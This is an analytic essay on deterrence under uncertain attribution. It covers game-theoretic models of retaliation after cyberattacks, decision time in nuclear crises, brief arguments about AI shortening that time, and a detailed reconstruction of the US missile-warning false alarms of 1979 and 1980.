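# Mistaken attribution, retaliation and decision time, from nuclear crises to AI

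## Deterrence, attribution and decision time

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would make it not worthwhile. Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards, from deterrence by denial, which relies on defences good enough that the attack would achieve too little. Nuclear deterrence is mostly punishment, because no country can reliably stop a large missile attack. Its effect depends on what the other government expects to suffer if it attacks and what it expects if it holds back. The RAND Corporation's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study of how conflicts grow, adds that a state can also discourage an attack by making restraint look safe.

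A threat to destroy any attacker assumes that the victim will notice the attack and know who made it. Strategists could mostly assume this for ballistic missiles, because a rocket's exhaust and path reveal where it was launched. In *Defending a New Domain*, William Lynn (2010), then US deputy secretary of defense, wrote that a missile "comes with a return address", whereas a computer virus generally does not. Two years earlier, a foreign intelligence agency had used an infected flash drive to put malicious code onto the networks of US Central Command. Lynn concluded that the Cold War model of assured retaliation does not apply to cyberspace, where deterrence would have to rely on denial. He repeated the line about return addresses when he unveiled the Pentagon's first cyberspace strategy, and added, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ambiguous Attacks*, that the United States was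 getting much better at identifying attackers, though the work was still laborious.

A missile's trajectory can show where it was launched, but not who gave the order or why. If it came from a submarine, the launch point is a patch of ocean, which may not identify the country responsible.

### What the victim has to find out

Attribution means establishing whether an attack took place, who carried it out and on whose authority. A government choosing its response also wants to know what the attacker intended. It can have a firm answer to one of these questions and still be wrong about another.

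A state can retaliate for an attack that never happened. *Dangerous Thresholds* recounts how, in August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin spent hours defending themselves against North Vietnamese attacks that never occurred. The United States bombed North Vietnamese naval facilities in response, and within days Congress had authorised the president to use force. With computers, the intrusion is real but often hard to classify. Lynn observed that many intrusions are closer to espionage than to acts of war.

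A government can know whose forces attacked without knowing whether the attack was ordered or intended. Historians still do not know who fired the first shot at Lexington in 1775, only that neither commander ordered it, and the exchange of fire that followed began more than six years of war. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain knew the aircraft were German and bombed Berlin the following night. That raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities.

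Errors about the first two matters, whether there was an attack and who made it, have standard names. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, sort them as follows, with examples from computer networks:

- A false alarm is a signal of attack when there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database; the hackers were working for the Michigan Democratic Party, which had hired them to simulate a Russian break-in.
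- A detection failure is a real attack that the victim does not notice. The Stuxnet worm disrupted centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site for over a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or domestic sabotage.
- A misidentification is a real attack blamed on the wrong party. In 1998 US investigators at first attributed intrusions into military computers to Iraq; the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

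An attacker can also cause a misidentification on purpose with a false flag, an operation disguised so that another party gets the blame. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence did this when it routed its attack on the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses.

Uncertain attribution weakens deterrence because an attacker who expects to be correctly blamed only some of the time will discount the threatened penalty accordingly. If the penalty is worth 100 and the chance of correct blame is 40%, the expected penalty is 40, so an attack that gains the attacker 50 is worthwhile. (Baliga and colleagues find subtler effects in their formal model, because one attacker can escape blame when another has a bad reputation.) False alarms and misidentifications, unlike detection failures, also lead to the punishment of a state that held back. The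 threat of punishment gives a government less reason to hold back if it thinks it may be punished whatever it does.

### Accidental, inadvertent and catalytic escalation

A mistaken reprisal can escalate a conflict into a larger war that neither government wanted. *Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds are subjective, and the two sides may not share them. For example, during NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one target for purely practical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the new weapon as a major escalation.

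That was inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act has an escalatory effect that was not intended. China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 is a far more serious case. As United Nations forces drove into North Korea, American officials considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to warn them, but too subtly, and did not realise that the warning had failed. Accidental escalation, by contrast, begins with an event that nobody in command intended, such as the navigation error that put German bombers over London, or a unit acting against its leaders' wishes.

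Inadvertent and accidental escalation require different remedies. A government cannot deter an opponent from inadvertent escalation, because the opponent does not know it has a choice to make. The government has to explain where its thresholds lie, which may mean admitting a weakness. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, clear orders and well-trained crews.

A catalytic war is a war between two states that a third party deliberately sets off. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* explains that the name comes from the chemical catalyst, which starts a reaction and is left unchanged by it. During the Cold War, people feared that a small or new nuclear power would push the United States and the Soviet Union into fighting each other. No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened, and many people thought the idea unworkable.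 Johnson (2021) acknowledges this in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, but argues that digital technology makes such a war more plausible because a third party would no longer need a bomb, only the means to deceive two states that have them. So far, this argument is supported only by reasoning and invented scenarios.

*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) describes a scenario in which a third party mounts a false-flag cyber operation against a state's nuclear command and control. This is the system of people, procedures and communications through which a government warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. The victim mistakes the intrusion for the start of a nuclear strike by its main rival. The intrusion and the victim's response are both deliberate, but the resulting war is based on a misidentification.

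*Wars are not accidents* (Lin-Greenberg, 2024) finds few conflicts that broke out without policymakers' authorisation and many in which leaders pulled back. American officials held off retaliating when Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In 2024, neither a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group that killed three American soldiers nor Iran's missile and drone barrage against Israel led to full-scale war. This record is good evidence against the view that leaders have little control over whether a crisis becomes a war. But no government in these cases stood to lose its ability to respond by waiting a day, and the danger of a mistake depends heavily on whether a government faces that risk.

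### How long there is to decide

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of nuclear deterrence, insisted in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that war is caused by decisions, not accidents, though accidents can trigger those decisions. If a country gains nothing by striking an hour sooner, it can wait for better evidence that a war has begun. But if speed is critical, the victim of a false alarm is under terrible pressure to act. It also knows that its enemy feels the same pressure, which gives it another reason to hurry.

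Decision time is the interval between the first sign of an attack and the last moment at which a response can still be chosen. That last moment depends on what the victim would lose by waiting. A state with a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces able to survive a first attack and retaliate, loses much less than a state whose missiles would be destroyed in their silos. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study ordered by the US Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) distinguish windows of hours or a few days from "highly constrained" ones of minutes. They point out that a president can always hold fire and keep gathering information, though in some circumstances that could leave the country worse off. A short window raises the risk of miscalculation because it leaves less time to find out what happened, draw up options, consult advisers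 and allies, and weigh the consequences. Chambers, Warden and colleagues also caution against treating time as the whole problem, because bad assumptions, groupthink and information overload can spoil a decision too.

Decision time is shortest for nuclear missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021), a long-range missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine closer to the coast might take half as long. A president who wants to retaliate before the warheads land must receive warning, decide and launch within that time. In a minute-by-minute timeline published in 2020 by Global Zero, a group that campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, an infrared satellite detects the missile's hot plume about one minute after launch. Andrew Brown of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies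 puts the US launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-launched ones. With a 30-minute flight, that leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for warning and decision. With a 15-minute flight, it leaves at most 13 minutes before land-based missiles must begin launching.

The president has even less time to decide, because officers must first assess the signal and explain it. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes. In 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, put it at three to seven minutes, according to a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

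Early warning systems, the networks of satellites, radars and command centres that detect and assess launches, have not always detected missiles at launch. According to the National Security Archive, the long-range radars that the United States had by the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning, because a radar can detect a missile only after it has climbed above the horizon. The infrared satellites that followed detect the launch itself, which raised the warning for land-based missiles to between 25 and 30 minutes. They also helped determine whether there was an attack at all, since the number and direction of the missiles can distinguish a test from an assault. No sensor could add as much time against a submarine close to shore, because the flight itself is short. A system built in the 1960s to watch for such launches gave three to seven minutes of warning.

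Tracing a cyberattack takes far longer than a missile's 30-minute flight. The forensic work may take months, Lynn wrote, if the attacker can be identified at all, and the trail often leads first to hijacked servers in neutral countries. The victim can usually wait, because a state that has lost weapon designs, or even part of its power grid, can still retaliate a year later. Slow attribution therefore weakens the state's threat of retaliation but doesn't force it to act before it knows who attacked.

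In a fast-moving crisis, however, leaders may have to decide how to respond before investigators can establish who was responsible for an intrusion and why. An intrusion into a warning network might be espionage, interference by a third party or preparation for a strike. Investigators could need weeks to determine which, while the victim fears that missiles will arrive within the hour. Officials also make some decisions before attribution by design. Lynn noted that automated network defences have to act so quickly that officials must set their rules of engagement largely in advance, before there is an attacker to identify.

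A government may have to choose its response before it knows who attacked it, or whether anyone did, and artificial intelligence could make this more common. Johnson argues that the digital age leaves less time for de-escalation once a crisis starts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that fear of losing a war fought at machine speed could push states towards launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack and before its warheads land. He adds that software which recognises a launch sooner could instead give leaders more time to decide. Militaries have only begun to bring AI into nuclear systems, and Horowitz judges the evidence too thin to settle which of these effects will prevail.

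## Why a fast reply to an uncertain attacker weakens deterrence

A government that suspects an attack but does not know who made it may let the attacker off or punish a state that did nothing. Baliga and colleagues built a game-theoretic model of this choice, mainly for cyberattacks. In the model, the threat of a reprisal deters an attacker only to the extent that attacking makes the reprisal more likely. Weak evidence also turns up when nobody has attacked, so a government that retaliates on it gets little deterrence for the risk it runs.

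### The model

One defender faces n potential attackers. With probability γ, one of them happens to get an opportunity to strike and decides whether to take it. The defender can't observe that decision, only a signal, which stands for everything it knows about the possible attack, such as the systems affected, the location of the servers and the style of the code. One possible signal is that the defender notices nothing unusual. Each signal has a probability πᵢ of appearing if attacker i struck and π₀ if nobody did. The defender then decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

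A potential attacker gains x if it attacks and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it, whether or not it attacked. The defender loses K if it is attacked. It gains y from retaliating, which might come from halting the attack, building a reputation or satisfying a wish for revenge, but it also loses 1 if the target was innocent. Baliga and colleagues assume that y is between 0 and 1, so the defender would always retaliate if it was sure who had attacked, and would never retaliate against a state it knew was innocent. They also assume that K is larger than y, so the defender would rather not be attacked than be attacked and retaliate.

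To decide, the defender works out the probability βᵢ that attacker i is guilty. If each attacker j takes an opportunity with probability pⱼ, Bayes' rule gives

βᵢ = γpᵢπᵢ / [nπ₀ + γ Σⱼ pⱼ(πⱼ − π₀)]

The numerator is proportional to the chance that i attacked and produced this signal, and the denominator to the chance of the signal from any cause, including a false alarm. Retaliating against i is worth y − (1 − β) on average, so the defender retaliates if y is at least 1 − β. With y = 0.25, it has to be 75% sure that i attacked. Because y is the benefit of retaliating relative to the harm of hitting an innocent state, the required certainty rises with that harm. If a mistake does a hundred times as much harm as a correct reprisal does good, the defender has to be 99% sure.

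In an invented example, there are two possible attackers, A and B, and one of them always gets an opportunity (n = 2, γ = 1). A takes its opportunities with probability 0.10 and B with probability 0.05. The defender sees a signal that appears with probability 0.8 if A attacked, 0.3 if B did and 0.01 if nobody did. Before the signal, the chance that A has attacked is 5%, because A gets the opportunity only half the time. For B it is 2.5%, which leaves 92.5% for no attack. Multiplying each of these by the probability of the signal gives 0.0400, 0.0075 and 0.00925. Dividing by their total gives a 70% chance that A attacked, 13% that B did and 16% that the signal is a false alarm. The chance of a false alarm is surprisingly high because periods without an attack are by far the most common, even though the signal appears in only 1% of them. A defender with y = 0.5 needs to be only 50% sure, so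 it retaliates against A, and three times in ten it hits a state that did not attack.

### What the threat of a reprisal deters

A potential attacker compares its gain x with the effective penalty, which is the amount by which attacking raises its risk of retaliation. For each signal, the penalty is πᵢ − π₀ multiplied by the probability that the defender retaliates after it. In the example, if the defender always retaliates after the signal, A faces a risk of 0.8 if it attacks and 0.01 if it passes up the opportunity, so the effective penalty is 0.79. If the signal instead appeared in 30% of quiet periods, A would still suffer retaliation after 80% of its attacks, but the effective penalty would be only 0.5 because A would often suffer retaliation for doing nothing. If the signal were equally likely with and without an attack, the threat to retaliate after it would have no deterrent effect.

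This argument applies better to false alarms than to misidentifications. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, explains the difference with speeding drivers. If the police misread speeds, a driver who keeps to the limit may be fined anyway, which reduces the reward for obeying the law. If they misread number plates, he may be fined for someone else's speeding, but that risk is the same however he drives, so it doesn't affect his decision. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, good behaviour likewise does not reduce A's risk of being blamed for B's attack.

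Misidentification can still weaken deterrence indirectly. Once the wrong person has been convicted, the police may stop looking for the right one. Someone who expects to be blamed for another person's crime also has less reason to refrain from committing it. Lando considers such effects small because so many people share the risk of wrongful conviction, though larger where an offender deliberately frames someone. This reasoning applies poorly to international politics, where a major attack may have only a few plausible suspects. The risk of wrongful blame can also have the opposite effect, because people may take extra care to avoid looking guilty, and a government might likewise keep its spies out of a rival's warning network. Economists still disagree. Garoupa and Rizzolli criticised Lando's argument in 2009, according to *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence Theory and Experimental Evidence*,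 while Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, again challenged the view that wrongful convictions hurt deterrence as much as wrongful acquittals.

### How one aggressive state gives cover to others

Suppose B becomes more aggressive and takes 25% of its opportunities to attack instead of 5%. Given the same signal, the probability that A was the attacker falls from 70% to 47%. The defender with y = 0.5 no longer retaliates against A, although neither A's behaviour nor the evidence has changed. A will then attack more often because it is safer to do so.

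Baliga and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them attack at least as often as before. The increase is limited because suspicion depends on how often the attackers strike relative to one another. If they all doubled their attacks, each would be only slightly more suspect than before, because a false alarm would be a less likely explanation.

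This makes it risky for a defender to concentrate on its worst enemies. Alexander Wolitzky, one of the model's creators, told MIT News, in *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, that North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity if the United States instinctively blamed Russia and China. Attacks by North Korea and Iran would in turn make Russia and China less suspect. False flags also exploit existing suspicion. In a version of the model where one attacker can imitate others, it prefers to imitate states that are already aggressive, as Russia did when it routed its 2018 Olympics attack through North Korea. It also prefers states whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence pointing to them is especially convincing.

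### When better attribution backfires

In 2015 the US Department of Defense called attribution a fundamental part of cyber deterrence and reported investing heavily in it. Baliga and colleagues find that the benefit depends on which kind of error the investment reduces. In their model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. Detecting more attacks also strengthens it if the defender can correctly identify who made the newly detected ones, or if its ability to tell attackers apart stays the same. Surprisingly, the defender also gains by failing to notice attacks that it could never attribute confidently enough to retaliate, because detecting them would only make the evidence against other attackers less clear.

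Better detection can weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks are hard to identify. In one example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who was responsible. It misses a third of each country's attacks. It correctly identifies the rest of Israel's, but it identifies only a third of Saudi attacks and mistakes the remaining third for Israeli ones. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. Iran retaliates against whichever country the evidence points to.

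Iran then becomes able to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look as if they came from Saudi Arabia. Apparent Saudi attacks no longer meet the 75% standard, so Iran stops punishing them, and Saudi Arabia begins to attack whenever it can. Some of those attacks look Israeli, which weakens the evidence against Israel until Iran stops retaliating against Israel too. Israel then also attacks whenever it can.

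Deterrence can also suffer when a defender refines evidence that was already good enough to act on. In a second example, the United States sometimes sees apparent attacks from North Korean servers, half of which are false alarms. It retaliates two-thirds of the time, and North Korea takes a quarter of its opportunities to attack. American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. The United States retaliates whenever they find it, but they find it in only a quarter of attacks, and its absence makes them doubt the rest. When the servers are the only evidence, the United States now retaliates one-third of the time, and North Korea takes a third of its opportunities.

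Both examples assume that attackers know how good the defender's attribution is. An improvement they didn't know about could only help the defender. The examples prove that better attribution can weaken deterrence, but they don't show how often this happens. More information also makes each reprisal more accurate, so a defender could be better off even if attacks became somewhat more frequent.

### Committing in advance

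So far the defender has chosen its response after the signal, when it is too late to deter the attack. A defender that could commit beforehand, through a published doctrine or standing orders, would also consider the attacks its threat would prevent. Baliga and colleagues prove that such a defender retaliates more often after at least some signals, and that no attacker strikes more often as a result. Advocates of automatic retaliation use the same argument. But the best commitment may also require the defender to retaliate less often when the evidence is ambiguous.

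In their example, a single attacker gets an opportunity to attack half the time. The defender sees a middling signal with probability one-third whether or not there is an attack, and a strong signal with probability one-half after an attack and one-sixth otherwise. Without a commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either signal, and the attacker takes every opportunity. The best commitment is to retaliate three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the middling one. The attacker then takes only half of its opportunities. Giving up retaliation after the middling signal doesn't weaken deterrence, because the attacker faced that risk whether or not it attacked. As attacks become rarer, the chance that a middling signal reflects a real attack falls from 50% to 25%.

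In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, an essay for a general audience, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky use this argument to advise the United States to commit to retaliating harder after clear attacks and holding back after ambiguous ones. They also recommend directing threats at the adversaries that are easiest to deter, meaning those whose attacks the United States can readily identify or that have the most to fear from retaliation, instead of the most aggressive ones. Their advice conflicts with a 2010 proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who launched an attack, and a rule based on it would punish many innocent states.

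A defender may also be unable to make its threats believable. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that can advertise its ability to retaliate but cannot prove it. In some equilibria the advertising deters the attacker, but in another the defender does better by luring the attacker into more attacks.

### What waiting is worth

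The defender in these models cannot postpone its decision to gather more evidence. A simple extension, which is not in the paper by Baliga and colleagues, puts a value on doing so. The defender is again 70% sure of A's guilt, but investigators can now look for a further trace. They will find it with probability 0.9 if A attacked, 0.2 if B did and 0.05 if nobody did. Given who attacked, if anyone, these probabilities do not depend on the first signal. Finding the trace raises the defender's belief in A's guilt to 95%, and failing to find it lowers that belief to 21%.

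With y = 0.5, retaliating at once is worth 0.5 − 0.295, or 0.205. If the defender waits, investigators have a 67% chance of finding the trace, in which case retaliation is worth 0.448. If they don't find it, the defender does not retaliate and gets nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.300 on average. All of the gain comes from not retaliating when the trace is missing, because A is innocent in about 79% of those cases.

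That assumes the defender can still retaliate later. If it might lose its forces in the meantime, the value of waiting shrinks in proportion. Waiting is still better if the chance of being able to retaliate later exceeds 0.205/0.300, or about 68%. This threshold depends heavily on y. A defender with y = 0.3 is barely willing to retaliate on the first signal, and it should wait even if it has only a 3% chance of being able to retaliate later. A defender with y = 0.8 needs to be only 20% sure who attacked, so it would retaliate with or without the trace and gains nothing by waiting.

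This calculation begins after the attack. Before it, a defender known to wait deters A slightly less in this example, because investigators sometimes miss the trace even when A is guilty. This lowers the effective penalty for attacking from 0.79 to 0.72. But waiting also cuts the chance in each period of a reprisal against an innocent A from 1.7% to 0.2%. If the first signal is less reliable and appears in more than about 8% of quiet periods, a defender that waits for the trace deters A better than one that always fires at once, provided that its forces survive the delay. Whether a fast reply weakens deterrence therefore depends on how often the warning is false. When the warning is very reliable, a fast reply does little to weaken deterrence but still leads the defender to punish more innocent states.

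### Retaliation as a classification problem

An alliance has the further problem of turning several governments' judgements into one decision. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, considers a coalition that jointly owns its deterrent, which no existing alliance does. Each member votes for retaliation with probability p if the adversary has attacked and probability q if it has not, and the coalition retaliates if the votes reach a threshold τ. The voting rule is then a binary classifier, like a medical test that sorts patients into sick and healthy. With n equal members, the probability of retaliating after a real attack is

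R(τ) = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = τ to n,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. The probability F(τ) of retaliating without an attack is the same expression with q in place of p. R measures the credibility of the threat, and F the risk of escalation by mistake. The adversary attacks if R is smaller than its gain from an unpunished attack divided by the sum of that gain and the cost of retaliation.

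One of Aambø's cases is a coalition of four well-informed members, with p = 0.85 and q = 0.05. The formulas give these results:

| Votes needed | Retaliates after an attack | Retaliates without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.9% | 18.5% |
| 2 of 4 | 98.8% | 1.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.0% | 0.05% |
| 4 of 4 | 52.2% | 0.0006% |

Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes under 14 combinations of p and q. On average, equal weights were best at separating real attacks from false ones, and giving one member all the votes was worst. With equal weights, the best threshold was usually two votes out of four, which Aambø calls a majority although it is only half. Under that rule, the group retaliated after 92% of attacks on average, and 12% of the time when there was no attack, excluding one case in which the members were close to guessing.

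An error rate of 12% would be intolerable for nuclear weapons. Aambø's measure of the best threshold, R − F, counts a missed attack and a false retaliation as equally bad. A coalition that feared false retaliation more would require three votes, which in the table reduces it about 29-fold while still answering 89% of attacks. Aambø also assumes that members judge independently and vote truthfully, but acknowledges that the independence is unrealistic. Allies that rely on the same satellite would tend to make the same mistake together, so a higher threshold would reduce false retaliation much less than it does in the table.

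### Counter-retaliation, fear and public pressure

All of these models end with the reprisal, but a real target can hit back. Baliga and colleagues imagine Iranian operatives stealing American fighter plans through a server in China. The United States blames China and paralyses its military networks, China responds by causing blackouts in Washington, and an American missile then kills two dozen Chinese programmers. They also note that misattribution could stop such a chain, since a state that cannot tell who hit it may not retaliate. They find that a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, while a milder one can weaken it by tempting the defender to use it when unsure who attacked. Leaving out counter-retaliation matters most for this finding, because a heavier reprisal may provoke a heavier reply. Baliga and colleagues also acknowledge that their model cannot capture the danger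 of making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

The models also assume that leaders weigh evidence correctly however frightened or hurried they are. Research on real decisions is divided. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) reviews some studies suggesting that officials who do not understand a cyberattack want to act decisively to regain control, and others suggesting that unfamiliarity makes them hesitate. In the paper's own experiment, 735 cadets at the US Military Academy read about an attack on American troops in Somalia. The attack was either armed or digital, and it came from the Iranian army, from insurgents sponsored by Iran or from insurgents with no known sponsor. The more deniable attacks made the cadets more likely to choose an escalatory response, but a less intense one.

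Part of that result may come from how Sukin and Hedgecock defined escalation. They counted moving from digital to armed force, or from a proxy to its sponsor, so a response to an armed attack by the Iranian army could hardly count as escalation. They also distinguish deniability from uncertainty, since an attacker can deny what everyone knows it did. The cadets' answers are therefore only indirect evidence of how a government would respond if it did not know who attacked it.

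In Baliga and colleagues' model, domestic pressure is only a part of y, which stays fixed, but public anger can grow while a government investigates. In Hedgecock and Sukin's survey experiment, *Responding to uncertainty* (2023), the public strongly supported retaliation whatever the scale of the attack, and the certainty and timing of attribution mattered more than the damage. According to *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, when it is unclear who was responsible, people rely on their existing views of the suspected country and give rivals less benefit of the doubt than allies. A government that yields to this pressure will tend to punish a familiar enemy, which is also the state that a false-flag attacker has most reason to imitate.

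## How false warnings of missile attack arose and were caught

Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences about signals that might have been missiles heading for North America, but none of the signals came from an attack. In June 1980 a false alarm sent bomber crews running to their aircraft, and the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to find out why. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), traces the path of a warning from the sensors towards the president. The report and government papers declassified since then make it possible to reconstruct several of these alarms almost minute by minute.

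### From the sensors to the president

Infrared satellites would give the first sign of an attack, and ground radars would confirm it some minutes later. Radar tracks the missile itself rather than its heat, so a heat source that triggers a false satellite warning should not trigger one from radar. Hart and Goldwater described this cross-check, known as dual phenomenology, as a fundamental feature of the system.

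Four command posts watched for an attack:

- the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado
- the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles
- the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon
- an alternate centre in Maryland

The newest radars, which scanned for submarine-launched missiles, and the satellites sent their data straight to all four. Most other radars sent theirs only to NORAD, which analysed everything and passed the results to the other three. Officers in Nebraska and Washington could therefore compare direct data from some of the sensors with NORAD's analysis of all of them.

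When a sensor picked up something suspicious, the duty officers at the four posts held a Missile Display Conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the armed forces took first steps to survive an attack. A Missile Attack Conference would bring in the president. Hart and Goldwater give these counts:

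| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile Display, possible threat | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat Assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile Attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences dealt with harmless heat sources, launches that threatened nobody and sensor adjustments. Press accounts give 148 possible threats and five threat assessments, one more of each than the senators' figures support. The extra threat assessment may come from a report by Congress's auditors, which lists one on 6 June 1980. According to Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), that listing is apparently a mistake. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written on the day of the alarm, confirms that the alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment.

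SAC's own procedure let its duty officer order bomber crews to start their engines in response to ambiguous data, without waiting for a conference, because the bombers would have only minutes to escape.

### Real objects mistaken for an attack

Some false alarms began with a real object. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the warning system generated a report of a missile attack. Staff quickly realized the report was false, according to the National Security Archive.

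At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A radar in Oregon was tracking what looked like a missile from a submarine, due to land 150 nautical miles off the coast. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) wrote that it was "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to bring Brzezinski and the defense secretary into the call, but he held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom added that he could have reached the president instantly, but the data were too uncertain for a confident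 decision.

Another check is the order in which sensors should detect an attack. In June 1978 a computer error at a radar in the northern United States led to a seven-minute threat assessment, the third that year. This radar was one of the last in the warning sequence, so earlier sensors should already have detected any real missiles. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) told Brzezinski that this made an attack very unlikely from the start.

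Using two kinds of sensor does not screen out the harmless launch of a real rocket, because the rocket is both hot and visible on radar. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during troop training. The possible paths of one of them covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment lasted five minutes, until it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). By then, the president's airborne command post had begun to roll. A Norwegian research rocket caused a similar alarm in Russia in 1995.

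### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to documents that the National Security Archive published in 2020. No sensor had detected anything. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation had somehow reached the live displays. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the simulation was convincing because it had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles.

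Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the false alarm of November 9, 1979 to Carter in a secret memo attached to Odom (1979) in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the alert procedures, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the data coming directly from the sensors did not match the display. The display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none of them, and the satellites had detected no launches. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first appearance of the test data that caused the alarm to NORAD's assessment that there was no attack.

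By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, but Harold Brown told Carter in a private memo that no nuclear forces had gone on alert. Brown's version is more credible because he was writing privately and admitted other mistakes, though he also wanted to reassure the president. Brzezinski's deputy called the memo an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball", and Carter wrote on it that he should have heard of the mistake immediately, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*.

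Investigators never found the exact cause of the failure, although newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure, which might have been a human error, a computer error or both. Harold Brown had already assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer made a repetition impossible. But test data entered the system as real twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980, the second time because an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that staff recognised both errors quickly and no forces reacted.

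### The faulty chip of June 1980

The alarms of June 1980 came from a device that formatted the output of NORAD's sensors and computers for transmission. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Nobody raised an alert on 28 May, when the display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the one in Maryland briefly showed 9,000, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

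The fault returned on 3 June. The surviving accounts differ on details, but Podvig has combined them into a timeline, given here in Washington time:

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD gives an all-clear |
| 2:29 | SAC's display has cleared; crews shut down engines but stay in their aircraft |
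| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon calls a Missile Display Conference |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon calls a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

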